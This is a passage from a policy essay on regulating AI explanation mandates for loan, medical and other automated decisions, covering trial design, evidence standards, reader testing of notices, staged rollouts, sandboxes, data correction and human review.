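If the trial is wrong one time in five, it is still the best choice by minimax regret, but the case for it is weaker. At the 85% probability of benefit derived from Haag's results, a full mandate now has a higher expected value than the trial (9.8 against 8.1). At 67%, the trial still has the higher expected value. A regulator therefore needs to judge how reliable a trial would be before deciding whether to run it.

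The coin-toss trial shows a weakness in minimax regret. Its largest regret is 8.8, lower than the 15 for having no mandate, so a regulator choosing among these three options by minimax regret would run a trial from which it learned nothing. The trial does well on this criterion because, like splitting the sites, it hedges between the two policies. By expected value, the trial would be a bad idea at even odds, with an average loss of 1.1. A regulator using minimax regret should check separately that the trial is informative.

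In the last row, the regulator adopts the full mandate whatever the trial finds. This could happen because companies have already bought the software, because politicians do not want to repeal a duty that sounds fair, or because researchers measured something that was certain to look good. Such a trial only delays the mandate and produces 84% of its gain or loss, so a regulator choosing by expected value should either adopt the mandate immediately or have none. Minimax regret also favours no mandate over this trial, since the maximum regret is 15 with no mandate and 16.8 with the trial.

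Even a useful trial can lead to a poor decision if the regulator applies the wrong test to its results. Researchers commonly keep an existing treatment unless a new one does better by a statistically significant margin. Their tests usually limit the chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment to 5% but accept a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov criticise this convention in medicine because it sets these limits without considering how much harm each error would do.

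Requiring statistical significance can greatly increase regret when the trial is small. Suppose the trial has only a 30% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit when explanations help. A regulator that requires significance will then usually keep the old rule and gain only 0.6 + 0.3 × 12 = 4.2 on average, for a regret of 10.8. In the same case, the trial's estimated effect would be positive about 92% of the time. If the regulator adopted the mandate after any positive estimate, its largest regret would fall to about 3.3. It would make more mistakes when explanations harm, but in this example the benefits it would no longer miss outweigh those mistakes.

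### How much evidence to require first

Researchers have had a similar argument about AI regulation in general. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argued that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". It also called for registers, incident reporting and more research on risks. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for policies that generate evidence as well as respond to it.

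*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies to the 2024 article that setting the standard too high can prevent regulators from ever getting the evidence. Companies hold much of it and often have no duty to publish it, and researchers tend to study effects that are easy to measure. The paper compares the debate over AI regulation to earlier ones over tobacco and climate change, in which industries called for more research to delay regulation. It quotes a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

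The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because both want more monitoring and incident reports. Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 article did not say what regulators should do to obtain them, and they propose 15 measures, including compulsory risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. They distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which usually cost less and can produce the missing evidence.

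An explanation mandate resembles the nutrition labels that Casper and colleagues give as an example of process regulation, but their argument only partly applies to it. They say the worst result of an overly broad registration rule is some unnecessary paperwork, whereas an explanation can do more damage. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, people who saw which features an algorithm used challenged fewer of its wrongful refusals. A letter explaining a decision also gives a regulator no evidence unless somebody records what the applicant does next. Their reasoning therefore supports a duty to count disputes and corrected decisions more strongly than it supports a duty to explain.

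The comparison with tobacco also has limits. Tobacco companies disputed that their product was harmful, whereas errors in credit records are well documented and the uncertainty is about whether explanations fix them. A lender facing stricter regulation might even support an explanation mandate as the cheaper option. The industry would then have an interest in exaggerating how well explanations work, and demanding evidence might not serve its interests.

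Casper and colleagues are right that delay has a downside, and the example can be used to estimate it. If the trial took three years instead of one, it would gain only 7.8 if explanations helped and lose 2.4 if they harmed. A full mandate would then have a higher expected value than the trial if the probability of benefit exceeded about 71%, compared with 89% for the one-year trial. A regulator can therefore insist on evidence without causing much delay, but only if it sets a date for deciding and keeps to it.

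### Who should bear the burden of proof

A common answer is that whoever wants to change the rules must justify the change. The outcome can then depend on which rule came first, even when the evidence is the same. US lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, so anyone who wanted to abolish that duty would have to prove that it does not work, while anyone who wanted the same duty for landlords in a state without one would have to prove that it does.

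It helps to separate the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the regulator. Deployers should usually have to produce the evidence, because they know how many people they refused, how many complained, and how many decisions they changed. Applicants and consumer groups cannot collect these figures. A small landlord may need a simpler duty than a national bank, but neither should benefit from failing to keep records.

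How much evidence a regulator should require before adopting a rule depends on what happens if the rule is wrong and how easily the regulator can withdraw it. Requiring a refusal letter to state the income or debt on file costs the lender little when the decision rests on a few recorded facts, and the applicant loses little if the information proves useless. A regulator could reasonably impose that duty on modest evidence, especially if it also thinks people are owed the reasons for decisions about them.

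The standard should be much higher when an explanation replaces another protection, as it can under the US exemption for medical software. A developer who wants that exemption should have to show that clinicians can use the explanation to catch errors, because patients may otherwise lose FDA review without getting another protection in its place.

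## Tailoring duties to context and testing explanations on their readers

A regulator can vary the explanation as well as the standard of proof, so that a surgeon and someone refused a loan receive different information. To do this well, the regulator has to know what each reader needs, and the most direct way to find out is to test explanations on those readers.

### Choosing an explanation by context

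Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, propose choosing an explanation in three steps. The first is to describe four parts of the context: the reader's expertise and available time, the harm the system could cause, the law and the rights at stake, and whether the operator needs explanations for its own purposes, such as safety certification. For a refused loan, the reader is a member of the public with perhaps a few minutes to spare, and the harm is the loss of the loan. US law requires specific reasons, and the lender needs an explanation mainly to comply.

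The second step is to find out which explanations are technically possible. A developer might apply a method such as SHAP to a finished model, or build a hybrid system that combines machine learning with explicit logical rules.

In the third step, the operator weighs costs against benefits to decide how much to explain about the system in general and how much about each decision. Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of cost, which the table applies to a lender.

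| Cost | What it could mean for a lender |
|---|---|
| Design | Building and maintaining software that produces reasons |
| Less accurate predictions | Giving up a better model because it is harder to explain |
| Records of each decision | Paying for storage and keeping personal data for longer |
| Exposure of trade secrets | Helping competitors copy the scoring method |
| Conflict with other aims | Helping fraudsters learn what to put on an application |
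| Less freedom in later decisions | Having to apply a stated reason to the next applicant too |
| Slower innovation | Delaying a new product while compliance staff review it |

If nobody can quantify a cost or benefit, the operator can score it as low, medium or high. The best explanation is the one with the greatest net benefit to society, and it can differ between readers of the same system's explanations. For example, if a partly self-driving car fails to slow for a cyclist, an engineer investigating the crash needs a detailed record of the car's decisions, while the driver only needed to know just before the crash that the car had not recognised the cyclist.

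The framework is a useful checklist, particularly because it requires an operator to identify the reader before choosing a method. Its weakest part is the assumption that explanations become more beneficial as the potential harm increases. Preventing errors matters more when the potential harm is serious, but an explanation may not prevent them. In the breast cancer study described earlier, more detailed explanations made clinicians less accurate at a task where mistakes can be fatal.

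Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applicants a year, 5,000 of them wrongly. Each corrected decision is worth $2,000 to the applicant, and explanations cost $150,000 a year. If explanations lead to the correction of 2% of the wrongful refusals, the benefit is 100 × $2,000 = $200,000, which exceeds the cost. If they lead to the correction of 1%, the benefit is only $100,000. Doubling the harm of each wrongful refusal would halve the correction rate needed to break even, from 1.5% to 0.75%, but explanations that led to no corrections would not be worth their cost however great the harm. Of all these figures, lenders are least likely to know the correction rate.

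### When firms compete on explanations

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) examines how an explanation mandate would affect competition. Its model has a regulator, two firms and many customers. The regulator chooses an explanation level, ξ, from 0 (no explanation) to 1 (a full explanation). Under a mandate, both firms must provide that level. Under an optional rule, each firm provides either that level or no explanation. The firms then choose the quality of their products, and then their prices.

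A customer who buys from firm i gets a benefit of

V + θq_i − p_i − t(1 − ξ_i)m_i

V is the basic value of the product, q_i is its quality, p_i is its price, and θ (theta) is how much this customer cares about quality. The last term is the loss from a poor explanation. This loss depends on how badly the firm's way of explaining suits this customer (m_i) and how much a bad fit matters (t). A full explanation removes the loss because it covers whatever the customer wanted to know.

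Firms have a reason to avoid full explanations. If one of two competing firms explains its decisions with counterfactuals and the other with feature attributions, each attracts the customers who prefer its method and can charge them more. Once both give full explanations, customers no longer care about the method, and the firms have to compete on price.

The next table applies the model's equations to invented figures for a mandate on two firms that use different methods. If a firm explained nothing, the worst possible fit would leave a customer worse off by the equivalent of $100. Each firm spends $1 on quality for every customer in the market and sells to half of them.

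| Required explanation | Price | Each firm's profit per customer in the market |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $49 |
| 50% | $50 | $24 |
| 90% | $10 | $4 |
| 98% | $2 | $0 |
| Full | $0 | −$1 |

With full explanations, neither firm can recover what it spends on quality, so both leave the market and customers get nothing. This is one way the model produces its main result, that a full mandate can make everyone worse off.

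The table also shows how narrow that result can be. Up to 98%, each increase in explanation raises the combined welfare of firms and customers, so in this example the model supports a strict mandate that stops just short of full explanation. If both firms use the same method, the model has no stable outcome above 16% with these figures, so the limit is much lower.

The 2022 paper finds that mandates generally do at least as well as optional rules for society as a whole, though sometimes they add nothing. The version published in *Marketing Science*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2025), instead assumes a regulator that maximises the benefit to consumers alone, and finds that flexible policies do better than full transparency or no regulation. In Davis's *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, a university summary that uses insurance as its example,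 the researchers suggest that customers may prefer less explanation if that encourages firms to offer better products, and recommend letting firms choose different levels of explanation.

This advice depends on several assumptions. One, in the 2022 model, is that explanations cost firms nothing because software such as SHAP is free. In practice, a lender must pay for staff and records, and may have to use a less profitable lending model. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) gives individual firms a way to estimate how much a right to explanation reduces their profits, and such an estimate could replace the assumed cost of zero.

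A more serious problem is that every customer in the model buys exactly one product, so nobody is ever refused. Explanations are a product feature that customers like, and they never help anyone correct a mistake. The woman whose bank has the wrong debt on file was refused, and she probably did not choose the bank for how well it explains refusals. Someone claiming benefits has only one office to apply to, and a patient in an ambulance does not compare hospitals. Without competition, the argument that optional explanations lead to better products does not apply.

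Partial explanations can also cause harm that the model leaves out. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows that people who rely on an explanation without access to the full model may misread the system and act against their own interests. For example, an applicant might save $14,000 on her bank's advice and be refused again.

The model is most relevant to extra explanations, such as an insurer's account of how it calculated a quote, in markets where customers can easily switch. It gives a regulator little reason to make refusal notices optional.

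### Tailoring without local evidence

Practitioners tend to favour tailoring. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight experts in law, compliance and AI about the EU AI Act. The experts wanted different explanation rules for different sectors and worried that vague duties would lead companies to provide superficial explanations just to comply. The sample was small, and because the researchers had contacted 50 people, the eight who took part were probably unusually interested in the subject. Rao makes a technical argument for tailoring, pointing out that one standard for every type of model ignores how much harder some models are to simplify than others.

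The main objection to tailoring is that it requires local evidence, which often nobody has collected. Without that evidence, a sector-specific rule may reflect little more than which groups lobbied hardest, and its detail may make it look better supported than a general rule.

Regulators can tailor some duties with very little evidence. They can know without a trial that a refused applicant cannot see the lender's file, that an emergency physician has little time to read, and that a Spanish speaker may need a letter in Spanish. But they need evidence to decide whether loan officers should see SHAP charts or whether patients make better choices with three reasons than with five.

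A regulator could therefore set a simple default, such as stating the recorded facts behind a refusal, and let a sector or company depart from it only after testing the alternative. Companies that want flexibility would have to produce the evidence to justify it. Two older areas of regulation show what such testing involves.

### How the EU tests medicine leaflets

The law prescribes much of the content of medicine leaflets, as it does for explanation notices, and many readers find both difficult. For medicines authorised since 30 October 2005, EU law requires the leaflet to "reflect the results of consultations with target patient groups" so that it is legible, clear and easy to use. *Performance-based readability testing of participant information for a Phase 3 IVF trial* notes that a new medicine cannot go on sale without a successful, documented test, and that companies have tested several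 thousand leaflets in the UK alone.

The law allows other kinds of consultation, but nearly all companies use a method called user testing. The European Commission's 2009 guideline describes the method (copy from Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM, 2025). The company first decides which messages matter most, such as how to take the medicine and which side effects are dangerous. It then recruits people who might need the medicine, including some who find written information difficult, but excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists.

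An interviewer then asks each person 12 to 15 questions in no more than 45 minutes. The questions use different words from the leaflet, so people cannot answer by matching phrases. Participants have to find the information, put it in their own words and describe what they would do. The company revises the leaflet whenever the answers reveal a problem, then tests the final version on two groups of ten new people.

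For a pass, 90% of readers should find each piece of information, and 90% of those should understand it. That is 81% of all readers, which the guideline treats as 16 out of 20. Each question has to reach this mark separately, so a company cannot make up for a confusing warning with an easy question about the medicine's name. The company must also send the regulator the questions, the answers and every version it tested.

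A document can reach the pass mark on every question even if few readers answer all of them correctly, because the 16 people who answer correctly can differ from question to question. *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet make it fit-for-purpose?* describes a test of a sheet for people considering joining a medical trial. Of its 21 questions, 18 reached the mark, but only 3 of the 20 readers answered all 21 correctly. A refused applicant has to complete every step of a dispute, so a test of a refusal notice should count how many people complete the whole task.

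Testing seems to have improved package leaflets, but not enough to make them good. *Study on the Package Leaflets and the Summaries of Product Characteristics* (van Dijk, Monteiro and colleagues, 2014), a review for the European Commission, found that people considered the newer leaflets clearer and easier to use. But the language was often still too complex, the print was small, and long lists of side effects could confuse or worry patients.

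Some of these problems come from gaps in testing. Regulators sometimes demand last-minute changes that nobody tests. Companies normally test a leaflet in only one language, and translators may turn its everyday wording back into formal language. A lender could make similar mistakes by testing an English notice and then adding a paragraph from its lawyers or translating it with software.

A later study, reported in GaBI Online's *Biosimilar drug packaging does not meet EU guidelines on readability*, criticised the leaflets for 35 medicines, relying partly on a formula that counts words, sentences and syllables. Such a formula is easy to apply and can identify very difficult text, but it is a poor substitute for asking patients because it cannot show whether they would find the right warning.

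Better understanding may also fail to change what people do. User testing usually leads to shorter sentences, clearer headings and plainer words. *Can we achieve better recruitment by providing better information?* cites earlier evidence that such revisions increase understanding. In *Optimised patient information materials and recruitment to a study of behavioural activation*, researchers randomly sent 11,531 people either standard information about a medical trial or a version improved through user testing. Of those sent the standard version, 1.9% joined the trial, compared with 2.0% of those sent the improved one.

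That result is not necessarily a failure, because some people may have understood the trial better and sensibly declined. But a refusal notice is meant to get wrong decisions corrected, so a regulator that measured only comprehension could approve a notice that left the number of corrections unchanged.

*European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) tested a summary of how the European Medicines Agency had decided to approve a medicine, in four rounds with ten members of the public each. This precedent suggests that regulators could test their own explanations in the same way.

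### How the US tested mortgage forms

In 2010, the US Congress told the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to combine two overlapping sets of mortgage disclosures. The bureau hired Kleimann Communication Group, a design and research firm, which began with ten rounds of interviews in several cities. More than 100 people, mostly consumers but also lenders and brokers, worked through draft forms while interviewers watched for mistakes. The designers revised the forms between rounds.

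Kleimann then compared the new forms with the old ones in a study of 858 consumers in 20 places, published in 2013. Participants used one set or the other to answer questions about sample loans. Those with the new forms gave about 29% more correct answers, a relative improvement that would, for example, turn 50 correct answers in 100 into about 65. An earlier experiment by James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo at the Federal Trade Commission, with 819 recent borrowers, had found a similar gain from a different prototype, which raised the share of correct answers from 61% to 80%.

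The larger comparison improves on the EU leaflet test, which has no comparison group. If 80% of readers understand a leaflet, a regulator still does not know how many would have understood the previous version or already knew the answer. The mortgage study avoided this problem, but because it compared two ways of disclosing, it could not show whether either was better than no disclosure.

A third experiment shows why that matters. In 2004, Lacko and Pappalardo tested a proposal by the US housing department to make mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them. More than 500 recent borrowers compared loans, some with the disclosure and some without. The information was accurate, but it led many people to choose a more expensive loan, apparently because they concentrated on the broker's payment instead of the total cost. This disclosure could have passed a comprehension test, because people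 may understand a figure and still give it too much weight.

### A test for a refusal notice

A test for an AI refusal notice could combine the two precedents. The lender would first improve the notice through a few small rounds of interviews, as with a medicine leaflet. A larger randomised test would then compare it with a notice that gives no explanation.

The readers should resemble people who apply for the loan, including some who have been refused, some who struggle with official letters and some who read in a second language. The lender's staff should not take part. Each reader would study an invented financial history covering income, savings and debts, then put it away, so that spotting an error depends on memory, as it partly does in real life.

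Each reader would receive two refusal letters at different points in the session, one correct and one resulting from a mistake. The mistakes should vary, because an explanation can help with one kind and do harm with another, as it did in the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment. For some readers the mistake would be a stranger's debt on their file, and for others it would be the wrong income or a model that left out an important fact.

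Half the readers would get letters with the explanation, and the other half would get the same letters without it. Both versions would include the same instructions for complaining. For each letter, readers would decide whether to accept the refusal or fill in a real dispute form. A dispute would count as valid if it identified the mistake well enough for a reviewer to find it.

The pass mark needs both a minimum increase in valid disputes of wrong refusals, such as 10 percentage points, and a maximum increase in disputes of correct refusals, such as 5 points. If 40% of readers make a valid dispute without an explanation and 50% make one with it, the test needs about 390 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

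The second condition matters because most real refusals are probably correct. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 refusals are wrong. If the share of wrong refusals that applicants dispute rises from 40% to 50%, there are 5 more valid disputes. If the share of correct refusals they dispute also rises, from 10% to 15%, there are about 48 more unsuccessful disputes. That may be an acceptable trade-off, but the regulator should make the choice knowingly and check that the lender has enough reviewers.

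An overall pass can also hide harm to some readers, as in these invented results.

| Readers | Share of the sample | Valid disputes without an explanation | Valid disputes with an explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who read official letters easily | 80% | 42% | 56% | +14 points |
| People who find official letters difficult | 20% | 32% | 26% | −6 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 40% | 50% | +10 points |

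The notice reaches the overall pass mark but seems to make things worse for the readers who most need help. But with about 80 of these readers in each half, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the loss of 6 could easily be chance. The regulator should treat this result as a warning and ask for another test with more people who find such letters difficult. If it plans to apply a separate pass mark to this group, it should have the tester recruit extra people from the start.

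This test would still overestimate success in real life. Study participants open the letter, expect to find something in it and do not have to worry about their rent. A pass would show that the notice can work, and the lender would then need to count disputes and corrections among real applicants.

Reader tests could also help where detailed rules have failed. In the retinopathy experiment, developers followed a long written policy and still produced explanations that few patients could use. Developers who watch ten people read a chart could find misreadings that following the policy did not prevent.

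### Who should pay for the test and who should run it

Small rounds of interviews are affordable. *Development and evaluation of user-tested Thai patient information leaflets* tested nine leaflets with 240 people over three rounds, or about 27 people per leaflet. The randomised test is more expensive. If it cost $50,000, a lender that sends 100,000 refusals a year would pay 50 cents per letter, while a landlord or credit union that sends 500 would pay $100.

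Small deployers should therefore be able to share tests. The software supplier or a trade association could test a common template, and each member could use it without repeating the test. EU rules already allow similar sharing for medicine leaflets. A company can rely on the test of a similar leaflet for a medicine of the same class or with the same safety issues. AKPPM's copy of the guideline still calls for new consultation in cases such as a new active substance or a particularly critical safety issue.

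For refusal notices, a shared test should cover the type of decision, the readers and the kinds of reason the system produces. A landlord who changes the logo on the notice can keep using the result, but one who switches from a points system with five inputs to a model with 200 should not, because the old test did not include the reasons the new model will give.

Any fixed test encourages companies to tailor their explanations to it. If the invented mistake is always a debt that belongs to someone else, a lender could make debts prominent in its explanations and leave everything else vague. The leaflet guideline bans trivial questions designed to ensure success, but it lets the company write the questions. A regulator could instead keep a large set of cases, choose some at random for each test and replace them regularly.

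Companies can also repeat a test until they pass. Suppose only 70% of all readers understand a certain point, and the pass mark is 16 out of 20. The notice would still have about a 24% chance of passing a single test, and about a 56% chance of passing at least one of three. Retesting after a genuine revision is sensible, but the regulator needs to see every attempt, including the failed ones.

EU companies may test their own leaflets or hire a contractor. That is reasonable while a company is improving a draft, because the people writing it learn most from watching readers. It is less suitable for the final comparison, since a contractor that often fails its clients' drafts may lose their business. The regulator could assign an independent tester from an approved list, charge the deployer according to its size, and publish the results. It should also repeat a few tests itself as a check,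 which would cost less than running them all.

### Introducing a duty in stages

A regulator can test explanations on readers before a rule takes effect, and can gather further evidence while introducing the rule in stages. Some organisations start early and the rest later, so the regulator can compare them. As the earlier calculations showed, such a trial is most useful if the regulator can still revise the rule.

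If an explanation duty applies to the largest banks first, any difference between them and small lenders may come from their size. If volunteers start first, any difference may arise because they are unusually well organised. Assigning start dates at random among similar organisations avoids both problems. The EU AI Act also takes effect in stages, covering credit scoring before medical devices, but the two are too different for a comparison to reveal much about the effects of explanations.

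Suppose corrections at the early lenders rise from 1 to 3 per 1,000 refusals. Over the same period, corrections at the later lenders rise from 1 to 2, perhaps because a newspaper has published advice on how to complain. The explanations then account for a rise of about 1 per 1,000 at the early lenders. Without the later group for comparison, the regulator would have attributed the full rise of 2 per 1,000 to the mandate.

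A staged introduction would have to measure wrongful refusals, disputes, corrected decisions and review times at both groups of lenders. Counting corrections alone could mislead, because a lender that starts making more mistakes also has more to correct. Independent reviewers could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody disputed. The regulator should also watch for delays as more lenders join, in case there are too few trained reviewers.

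### What an AI sandbox could test

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, usually with advice and some protection from penalties. The experts interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues saw sandboxes as a safe way to test how to comply with the AI Act's vague requirements. The Act requires EU countries to provide sandboxes, and the authority in charge must write an exit report on what each participant did and learned.

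To show whether an explanation works, a sandbox would have to include the explanation's intended readers, cases where the AI is wrong, and a comparison group that doesn't see the explanation. A sandbox for a hospital system should measure how often clinicians reject bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Asking only engineers and lawyers whether an explanation looks clear would repeat the mistake of judging it without its readers.

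No AI sandbox appears to have published a controlled test of whether explanations improve decisions or help people correct them. In one of the closer examples, the Norwegian data protection authority's sandbox worked with Secure Practice, whose software profiles employees' security habits. The project used focus groups to explore how employees might react to the software. Focus groups can reveal what people want to know, but they do not show whether people can use an explanation to catch a mistake.

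Sandboxes have other limits as a source of evidence. Companies volunteer for them and receive help that others will not get, so a good result may not hold for companies outside the sandbox. Under the AI Act, an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, which could keep failures hidden. A regulator could require companies to agree, as a condition of entry, that the results of any explanation test will be published without trade secrets.

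### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review date requires the regulator to reconsider a rule, but the rule continues unless someone changes it. An expiry clause ends the rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The difference matters most when the evidence is still unclear on the review or expiry date, because whether the rule continues then depends on the default.

US mortgage forms have been through such a review, because the law requires the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to assess its significant rules within five years after they take effect. The new forms had done well in comprehension tests, and the bureau's 2020 assessment found that they helped borrowers locate and compare important information. But the evidence on whether borrowers shopped around more was inconclusive.

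A review of an explanation mandate would be more informative if the rule specified what to measure and required deployers to record it from the first day. For a duty to affected people, the measures would include refusals, requests for explanations, disputes, corrected decisions and the cost of compliance. For a duty to decision-makers, they would be the decision-makers' accuracy with and without explanations, recorded separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. Deployers would also need to record major changes to the model or the notice, since a five-year average could combine results from several different systems.

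Fixed review dates can be too slow for AI. A regulator could bring a review forward when a deployer replaces its model, when corrections fall sharply, or when new research changes the overall evidence. The self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI could be one trigger, but the regulator would still need figures from the sector itself.

Expiry clauses suit duties that might do harm, such as a requirement to show clinicians a particular kind of chart. If nobody can show after several years that the chart helps, the regulator has good reason to stop requiring it. Expiry clauses suit basic duties to affected people less well, because a company that dislikes the duty could keep poor records and wait for the rule to lapse. The regulator can remove that incentive by extending the duty automatically for any company that has not supplied its data.

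## Protections that do not depend on understanding the explanation

A regulator that doubts whether explanations work can also require protections that help people even if nobody understands the explanation. Some let people correct wrong data, ask for a human review or opt out of the automated process. Others require organisations to keep records, submit to audits or prove that a system performs well before they use it. Each protection avoids some steps between a faithful explanation and a corrected decision, but somebody still has to act and needs information to do so.

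| Protection | Who has to act | What they need to know | Steps it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of data | The affected person, then the deployer | The facts on file and the true facts | Understanding the model's reasons |
| Human review | Usually the affected person, then a reviewer | The evidence in the case and how the system works | Understanding the model's reasons, and sometimes recognising the error |
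| Opt-out | The affected person, before the decision | How the alternative process compares | Challenging the system's decision afterwards |
| Record-keeping | The deployer | Which data, model version and reasons produced each decision | None directly, but reviews and audits need the records |
| Audit of outcomes | An auditor or regulator | Results for many people, checked against the truth | Every step the affected person would have to take |
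| Proof before use | The deployer, then a regulator or the public | How well the system and its staff perform together | The whole path, for errors it prevents |

### Correcting the record

The woman in the loan example only needs to see the collection account on her file and recognise that it isn't hers, which she can do without knowing how the model weighed it. The act that the Colorado General Assembly passed in 2026 requires a deployer, after an adverse decision, to tell anyone who asks how to obtain the personal data behind it and correct anything factually wrong.

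The Colorado Department of Law's first draft of the rules would have made this right quite strong. The bank would have had to give her every piece of personal data it used about her, along with her score. If the bank had got the record from another company and had no documents to support it, her statement that the record was wrong would have been enough. She could then have asked the bank to repeat the decision with the right data. Where possible, the bank would have had to suspend the original decision in the meantime. Suspension would do little for someone waiting for a loan, but it could let a tenant stay in her home.

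Correction under the act fixes only mistakes that begin in the data, because the act does not require anyone to correct opinions, predictions or scores. If bad data caused 300 of every 1,000 wrong refusals, correcting every data error would still leave the other 700, including refusals of people the model misjudged because it ignored their income.

Correcting the bank's copy may also leave the original error in place. Under the October draft, a deployer that did not hold the relevant data would have had 15 days to list every third party that did. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for 45 days and again wanted companies to name only their direct supplier. The longer deadline seems reasonable. But if a credit bureau got its record of the debt from a collection agency, the applicant may have to contact the agency to keep the same error from reaching the next lender.

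There is good evidence that people can find errors in their own data. In the Federal Trade Commission's 2013 study of credit reports, 1,001 consumers reviewed their reports with help from a researcher. About 26% found an error that could have mattered, and about 21% got at least one report changed after a dispute. They didn't need an explanation of any lender's model, but most refused applicants don't have that kind of help. The commission later surveyed 121 participants whose disputes had not ended as they wanted. Of these, 84 still believed their reports contained errors, and about half of those planned to drop their disputes.

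### How often people ask for a review

Correction and review usually depend on people asking for them. Colorado and California have no figures yet, but US health insurers have reported appeals for years. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones they reconsidered. Insurers therefore reversed about 9.6% of all refusals, at least in part.

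People probably appeal their strongest cases, so insurers might not have reversed four in five of the refusals that nobody appealed. But if they would have reversed even two in five, patients missed out on more than a million approvals. Appeals are much rarer in the plans that people buy through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, where people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023 and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals they reconsidered.

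Not all of these refusals involved AI, and a doctor's office often handles the appeal. A rejected tenant has no such help, so people might use Colorado's review right less often. The state may not find out, because the act does not require a count of reviews or reversals. It does require the attorney general to report each year, from 2028, on enforcement actions and on the chances companies had to fix violations.

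### What counts as a meaningful review

Colorado's act entitles people to meaningful human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the act's definition, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limits and the principal factors that produced it.

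The August draft would also have required, where feasible, a reviewer who was neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. It would have barred senior managers from steering the reviewer and prohibited the use of AI to assist in the review. The deployer would have had 45 days to reply, with reasons specific to the evidence.

Crenshaw complained that the October version was still more prescriptive than the act, and described the act as requiring only a trained person with authority to override the decision. This description omits the duties to consider evidence and not to default to the output, which are much harder to satisfy than the requirements for training and authority. The complaint is fairer about the ban on AI assistance, which has no obvious basis in the act and could stop a reviewer from using software that only checks a file for contradictions.

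Thornhill, the graduate student who commented on the notices, also wanted stronger rules on reviews. According to Contestability, Thornhill asked for protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending and for records, made during the review, of what the reviewer actually considered.

Two examples in the August draft show how much a review can depend on what the affected person already knows. In one, a landlord declines to renew a tenant's lease. The tenant obtains her data, sees that it lists breaches of her rental agreement that an investigation had cleared her of, and sends proof. The reviewer has to consider that proof. In the other, a shop refuses a customer a credit card, and the customer asks for a review without raising a specific objection. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, and confirms the refusal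 without examining the evidence behind the score. If somebody else's debt had lowered the score, the reviewer would not find the error.

Companies and officials also disagreed about when a deployer may refuse a review. The August draft listed factors such as the size of the harm, whether it was reversible, the cost of the review and the deployer's capacity. The draft required the deployer to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. It presumed that a review was reasonable when someone was severely and irreversibly denied a basic human need.

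SIFMA wanted the rules to limit basic needs to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to exclude lending decisions. Excluding all lending seems too broad because, although a credit card plainly isn't a basic need, being refused a mortgage can leave someone without a home. SIFMA also asked the department to leave out loan servicing and debt collection, but the adopted rules expressly cover both, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules also set out when a company may decline a review. Staney reports that the 45-day limit and the ban on AI assistance remain in the rules.

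### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A review can meet all of these conditions and still fail if the reviewer does not notice what is wrong. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory version of an AI system or one designed to be fair.

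The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias when they used the fair system, although their own biases still had an effect. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. The study used scenarios rather than real applications, but the participants did this kind of work for a living, which makes the result more relevant than those of most online experiments.

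Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, had predicted this kind of failure. In a 2022 article he examined 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some preserve the discretion of staff, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that research mostly suggests people can't. He also thought the policies could do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about faulty systems and letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the results.

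A study of a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives some reason for optimism. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, the system showed some wrong scores because of a technical fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault.

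The type of mistake may explain the difference. Hotline staff could look at the family's records and hear what the caller reported, so a wrong score could contradict what they knew about the case. Discrimination is much harder to spot in a single case, because a manager reading one woman's application cannot see whether the system refuses women more often than similar men. If this explanation is right, human review suits errors that contradict the evidence in a file, while finding discrimination requires comparing many files.

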